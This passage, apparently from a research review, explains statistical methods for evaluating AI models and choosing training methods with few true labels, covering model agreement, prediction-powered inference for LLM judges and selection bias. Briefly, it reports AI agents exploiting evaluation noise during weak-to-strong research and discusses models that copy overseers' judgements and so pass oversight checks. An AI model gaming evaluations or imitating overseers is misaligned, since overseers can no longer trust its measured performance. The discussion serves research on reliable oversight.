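In these tests too, the researchers used true answers to choose the layer and, for fully label-free directions, to decide which end of the direction meant "true". The methods failed despite this help, so users without true answers could expect worse results. The study didn't cover fine-tuning methods or internal coherence maximisation, although it included a prompting method that needs less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mixtures were artificial. But the tests show that success on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of success on data with a strong distraction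 or a rare class, and a team may not know that its data have either.

### Agreement and shared errors

When there are no known answers at all, a team can still check whether answers agree. It can ask one model the same question in two ways (consistency), or put the question to several models. For questions with two possible answers, exactly one side is wrong whenever two sets of answers differ. Therefore

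average error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

If two models disagree on 18% of programs, their average error rate is at least 9%. But their agreement on the rest gives no useful upper limit, because both could be wrong on every program where they agree, which would make the average 91%.

To learn more, the team has to assume something about the errors. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and 98.8% of those shared answers are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree on everything and are still right only 90% of the time. The models look more reliable in the second case to someone who can see only how often they agree.

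With three models and independent errors, the agreement rates even reveal each model's accuracy. Let p₁ be the accuracy of the first model and a₁₂ the share of questions on which the first two agree. Then

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If each pair agrees on 68% of questions, the formula gives 0.36, so the accuracy is 80%. (It could also be 20%, so the team must assume that the models are better than chance.)

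Now suppose the three models are all wrong on the same tenth of the questions, and on the rest each is independently right eight times out of nine. Each is still 80% accurate, but each pair now agrees on 82.2% of questions, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90% and therefore an error rate half its true value.

Jeon and colleagues' method depends on a similar assumption. It starts with the examples on which all the weak teachers agree, then learns each teacher's weight while training the student. The most accurate teacher usually got the most weight, even though the method was never given information about which one that was. In a test with corrupted images, the student beat its teachers' average accuracy on 17 of 19 kinds of corruption, though often by less than a point. Their explanation assumes that the combined answer resembles the best teacher's. If most teachers share a mistake, the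 weights will favour it.

Peer prediction is a more careful way to use agreement. Economists devised it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. One simple version subtracts the agreement that would occur without any information about the particular question:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Two models that always answer "safe" agree perfectly in both cases, so they score 0 and get no reward for giving the same answer every time. If half of the programs are safe, two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

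However, two models that call a program safe whenever its comments sound confident will agree every time. If half the programs have such comments, the models score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as two perfect models would. Internal coherence maximisation has the same weakness, because the labels "confident" and "not confident" are also easy to predict from one another and can satisfy the same rules of logic.

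A team can estimate how much two models share errors by testing them on questions with known answers. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would coincide on 1% of questions. If they coincide on 6% instead, then 6.5% of the answers the models agree on are wrong, rather than 1.2%. This correction assumes that errors coincide as often on the questions nobody can check. Models trained on similar text may share more errors there, since they learned from people who didn't know the answers.

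### From checkable to uncheckable questions

The remaining option is to extrapolate. A team can tune a method on easy questions, test it on the hardest ones the team can check, and assume that it will still work on slightly harder ones. The company, for example, might tune on short programs and test on long ones that specialists have spent weeks examining.

There are good reasons to expect some transfer. If a capable model already has the information needed to answer a hard question, supervision only has to get it to report that information, and easy examples may be enough. Methods can also transfer further than expected. For example, the best result on malicious commands came from training on comparisons of numbers. In a 2026 project at Anthropic, an AI agent searched for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. The best fixes also worked on benchmarks withheld from the search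 and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Testing a method on a wide range of tasks strengthens the case for it. If the method succeeds on all of 22 tasks drawn at random from some population, a team can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 13% of that population. But tasks that nobody can check are not part of that population, so the calculation doesn't cover them.

Burns and colleagues point out that their models may have seen people discuss the test tasks during pretraining, which would make the relevant knowledge easier to draw out. Knowledge that no person has might not appear in the training data. Their student models also had little practice imitating small models, whereas future models will have had a lot of practice predicting people, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied their teachers' mistakes.

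Trends can also be opposite on different tasks. With a fixed teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on chess puzzles. A team extrapolating to a much stronger model would therefore be optimistic or pessimistic depending on which tasks it had used. Even results on harder questions can be misleading. In the automated research project, some ideas exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data and still scored well on the separate, harder test sets.

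The hardest case is a model that has learned to give the answer a person would give. It behaves the same as a truthful model on any question that its overseers answer correctly, so adding more such questions can't distinguish the two. Sandwiching can, because it includes questions that the non-experts get wrong and the experts get right. If the company's staff tend to miss a certain kind of flaw, programs with that flaw would show whether the model has copied their judgement. But a model that imitates the experts would still pass, and nobody at the company could write the questions to catch it.

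## What do a few true judgements add, and how should they be used?

A team that can't afford expert judgements throughout training may still be able to buy a few. If specialists check 200 of our team's summaries against the source documents, the team has to decide how to use the verdicts.

### Should true labels go into training?

Musgrave and colleagues argue that any labelled target data should go into training, because some labels are better than none. On this view, a team that keeps true labels for validation is wasting them.

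However, choosing between models can take far fewer labels than training one. Suppose one classifier is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The better one will score higher on fifty labelled cases about 98% of the time, but fifty labels are seldom enough to teach a network a new task. Labels used for training also can't serve as an independent check, since the model may have memorised them. Wang and colleagues, who studied the street-scene systems, point out that few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on labelled examples, so most teams need some labels anyway.

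They used the same labelled street photographs either to choose the settings of an adaptation method or to fine-tune (train further) a model that had learned only from video-game images, and measured how many labels it takes before fine-tuning becomes the better use. The scores are again the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 30 random splits of the data.

| Use of the labelled photographs | 1 photo | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
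|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 34.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| Choosing settings for IAST | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Choosing settings for CBST | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Choosing settings for AdaptSegNet | 38.7 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 40.4 |

One labelled photograph was enough to find settings that reached 96% to 99% of each method's best score. Each photograph has a label for every pixel, so it carries much more information than a single label in most tasks. More photographs hardly improved the choice of settings, but they kept improving fine-tuning, which overtook the best adaptation method at about 40. A team can also split its labels. Training on 40 photographs and using ten to choose the checkpoint gave a score of 51.9, almost as good as training on all 50.

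A similar dispute concerns weak labels, which come from low-effort sources such as keyword rules. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested methods that learn from weak labels on eight English-language datasets. When they also tuned these methods on weak labels, the trained models were barely more accurate than the weak labels and no better than models with random settings. Tuning worked with true labels. With fewer than five true labels per class, using them to tune COSINE, one of the strongest methods tested, was better than training on them directly, but with ten to twenty per class, direct training usually did better.

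Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that those datasets were too easy. They confirmed the low crossover points on most of the old datasets, then tested harder tasks with more classes or specialist content. On two of these, direct training needed more than 1,000 true labels to catch up. On a set of legal clauses, it was still about 5% behind with all 200 available labels.

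The papers disagree partly because they count labels differently. One of the harder tasks is to sort bank customers' questions into 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are only 13 per class, within the range Zhu and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues also compared direct training with a stronger method, which trains on the weak labels first and then on the true ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend the same combination as a baseline, although with 50 true labels per class it improved on direct training by less than 1% on six of their eight datasets.

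Choosing between reward models takes fewer expert verdicts than choosing between policies. A team can test any number of reward models on the same set of expert comparisons of existing summaries. But a verdict on one policy's summary is not direct evidence about another policy's summary, so each policy needs its own verdicts. Fifty verdicts on each of twenty policies come to 1,000, which the team could instead have used to train one better reward model.

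### Correcting an automated judge

Suppose a language model has judged 10,000 of a policy's answers and approved 80% of them. Experts check a random 200 and approve 72%. The judge wrongly approved 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 4.

The judge's average is precise but biased, and the experts' average is unbiased but noisy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them by subtracting the judge's average error on the expert-labelled sample from its average on the large one:

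estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), y is the expert's, N is the number of answers only the judge assessed, and n is the number the experts labelled. The judge's approval rate was too high by 10% − 2% = 8 percentage points, so the estimate is 80% − 8% = 72%.

The experts alone gave the same figure, but the combined estimate is more precise. Its standard error is

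√(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

The judge's error is +1 for 10% of answers, −1 for 2%, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The combined estimate has a standard error of √(0.1136/200 + 0.16/10,000), or about 2.4 points. With the expert labels alone, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/200), or about 3.2 points, and the team would have needed about 345 labels to match the combined estimate. The judge's uncorrected average has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it is 8 points too high.

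A bad judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge had approved answers by tossing a coin, the standard error would be about 4.8 points, because the correction would add the noise of the coin tosses to that of the expert labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adjusting how much the predictions count. For an average, this means mixing the two estimates:

λ × (corrected estimate) + (1 − λ) × (experts' average)

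The best λ is the covariance of the judge's and experts' verdicts, divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example, the best λ is 0.76, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.3 points. With the coin-tossing judge, the best λ is 0, so the estimate is just the experts' average.

The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works, but the experts must label a random sample. Suppose the judge overrates short answers by 2 points and long ones by 26, and a quarter of the answers are long. Its average error is then 8 points. If the experts label only short answers because these take less time, the estimate is 78% instead of 72%, and they can't detect the mistake from the data.

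The team must also keep the 200 labels out of the judge's development. If the team rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit those labels, the error measured on them will be smaller than the error on the other 10,000.

Some samples are better for training than random ones. Zhu and colleagues found that true labels helped most when many of them contradicted the weak labels, and that performance fell substantially when more than 70% agreed. Our team might therefore want to train on summaries where specialists disagree with the ordinary annotators, but it would have to correct for how it chose those summaries if it also used them to estimate an average.

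### How much can the judge save?

With unlimited judge verdicts and the best λ, the estimate is as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example this factor is 1.9.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A judge that approves everything would also be right 90% of the time, but would provide no information. A judge that examines the answers but is wrong on 10% of them, split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, provides some information, but unlimited verdicts from it help only as much as 25% more expert labels.

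In tests on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of true judgements needed by more than half. It did so only when one of the best available models judged much weaker ones. This limits the benefit for teams at the frontier, whose newest model is likely to be better than any available judge.

A judge that usually agrees with the experts can still rank candidates wrongly. The judge in the example agrees with them on 88% of answers, which alone allows a bias of up to 12 points in either direction, and the bias can differ between candidates. Two candidates would have to differ by more than 24 points before the judge's uncorrected averages were certain to rank them correctly. A weak judge can even reverse the order. Suppose each question has two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right.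 The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where a correct answer counts as a mistake, so the more accurate models score lower. To rank candidates reliably, the team needs expert verdicts on each candidate's answers so that it can correct each average separately.

Several papers from 2026 adapt the method to language models. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic metrics by how much expert work they save, which is more useful to a team on a budget than comparing them by agreement alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approval into the estimate.

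Other papers address weaknesses in the original assumptions. The usual confidence intervals rely on large samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers a tool for small ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) observes that most earlier work chooses the tasks or pairs of models without looking at previous votes. Its method lets an evaluator use those votes to choose the next pair, so the evaluator can collect more votes on models that are hard to separate.

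### The price of choosing among many candidates

An error bar for one candidate is too narrow for the winner of a large contest. Hoeffding's inequality, which Oliver and colleagues used for a single model, can also cover many. If k candidates are each tested on n labels, the chance that at least one measured average is off by more than ε is at most k times the limit for a single candidate. Setting this larger limit to δ gives

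ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 100 candidates, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(ln 4,000 / 2,000), or about 6.4 points. The team can be 95% confident that every measured accuracy is within 6.4 points of the true one. The chosen candidate could still be up to 12.9 points worse than the best, which is twice the margin before rounding.

The error bound is 4.3 points for a single candidate and 8.0 for 10,000. It therefore grows slowly as candidates are added, as long as one set of labels can test them all, but halving it takes four times as many labels. The bound is conservative. If the candidates are all about 70% accurate, a normal approximation gives 5.0 points instead of 6.4.

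Verdicts used to compare policies have to be divided among them. If the team spreads 1,000 verdicts over 100 policies, each policy gets ten, and an approval rate near 70% has a standard error of 14 points. If a validator that is easier to run, such as an off-policy estimate, first cuts the list to five, each policy gets 200 verdicts and the standard error falls to 3.2 points. The shortlist helps only if it contains a good policy.

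The bound also assumes that the team settled on its candidates before looking at the labels. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only each set's score. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote over all 100 sets. The vote will score about 60% on those questions, because each score revealed a little about the hidden answers and the vote combines that information. On new questions it will score about 50%.

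The same problem affects a team that tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and uses the result to design the next change. Each round has two possible outcomes, and each can lead to a different next candidate, so after 100 rounds the team could have reached any of about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Putting that number into the formula raises ε from 6.4 to 19 points. Few people exploit noise so thoroughly, but some of the AI agents that worked on weak-to-strong training did something similar.

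The simplest protection is a second sample. If the team selects a candidate with 700 labels and uses the other 300 only once, to test the winner, the final estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points at 70% accuracy, however many candidates the team tried. The second sample removes the bias from picking a lucky winner, but the team still has the advantage of information that a user would lack.

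### Counting true evaluations

Offline reinforcement learning has made the most progress in reporting that advantage. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose plotting performance against the number of policies a user can test in the real environment.

The plot needs no new experiments. Suppose researchers have trained N policies with random settings, measured them all, and sorted their values from V₁ (worst) to V_N (best). A user who runs b policies picked at random, and keeps the best, can expect

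Σ Vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ]

The bracket is the chance that the best of the b draws is policy i. If three policies are worth 40, 60 and 90, the user can expect 63 from one draw, 74 from two and 80 from three. (The formula allows the same policy to come up twice.)

Applied to another group's published results for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the formula gives these expected returns:

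| Algorithm | Settings tried | 1 policy run | 3 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| Critic-regularised regression | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | – |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | – |

A user who can run only one policy would do equally well with conservative Q-learning or behavioural cloning, and a user who can run three would do slightly better with behavioural cloning. A conventional results table would put conservative Q-learning far ahead, at 2,832 against 2,179, and would not show that one algorithm had ten times as many settings to choose from. BREMEN, another offline method, overtakes critic-regularised regression only when the user can run about eight policies.

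The best validator for choosing the shortlist also depended on the budget. With small budgets, choosing policies at random was often competitive and sometimes best. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their plot is poorly suited to risky applications because it shows only the best policy tried. A hospital, for example, also cares about the harm the other policies do during the trial.

Their calculation assumes that running a policy reveals its true value, but measuring that value may take many episodes. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) therefore count individual episodes. They train 20 policies per algorithm and repeatedly draw eight of them for a simulated user, who sees the score of one episode at a time. A standard rule chooses which policy to run next, favouring those that have scored well or that the user has seldom tried. After each episode, the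 researchers record the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.

More evaluation sometimes made the choice worse. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while seven others each score 90 half the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 60. A user who has tried the steady policy and one erratic one will prefer the erratic one half the time. After trying all eight once, the user will prefer an erratic one 99% of the time, because at least one of the seven will probably have scored 90. The user needs repeated runs to see that the steady policy has the better average. Jackson and colleagues call the erratic policies distractors, and found a group of them among policies trained for Hopper. A user who can run only ten episodes would face this problem even if it didn't show up in a paper that averages each candidate's score over hundreds.

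### A reporting procedure

These results suggest a procedure that a reward-learning paper could follow:

1. Fix the selection rule before seeing results on the test tasks. The rule includes the validator, the range of each setting and the number of runs. Jackson and colleagues treat the range as part of the method, because a method with different ranges for different tasks is really several methods.
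2. Develop the method and the validator on separate tasks. The test tasks should also differ from these in kind. In the same study, three methods whose developers had tested them only on simulated locomotion never ranked above sixth of ten on any other kind of task.
3. Record every use of the truth, including early stopping, the choice of prompts and decisions about the algorithm. These uses are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues count the true labels used for validation and training, but for one dataset people had also read 250 labelled examples to write the rules behind the weak labels.
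4. Report the results of default settings, realistic selection and oracle selection side by side, for the baseline as well as the new method. If the method uses any true labels, include a simple model trained on the same labels.
5. Plot performance against the number of true evaluations, counted in the unit that costs the user money, such as expert verdicts or robot trials.

The main table might look like this, with invented figures for the share of summaries that specialists approve:

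| Method | Default settings | Chosen by held-out comparisons | Chosen with 200 expert verdicts | Oracle selection | Expert verdicts used in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 58% | 66% | 70% | 78% | 2,400 |
| Baseline | 64% | 68% | 70% | 71% | 300 |

With oracle selection, the new method beats the baseline by 7 points. A team with no access to specialists would do better with the baseline, and a team that can get 200 verdicts would do equally well with either. The oracle gap under held-out comparisons is 12 points for the new method and 3 for the baseline, so a better validator could make the new method worth using. The new method also had eight times as much expert help during development (last column), which may explain part of its lead.
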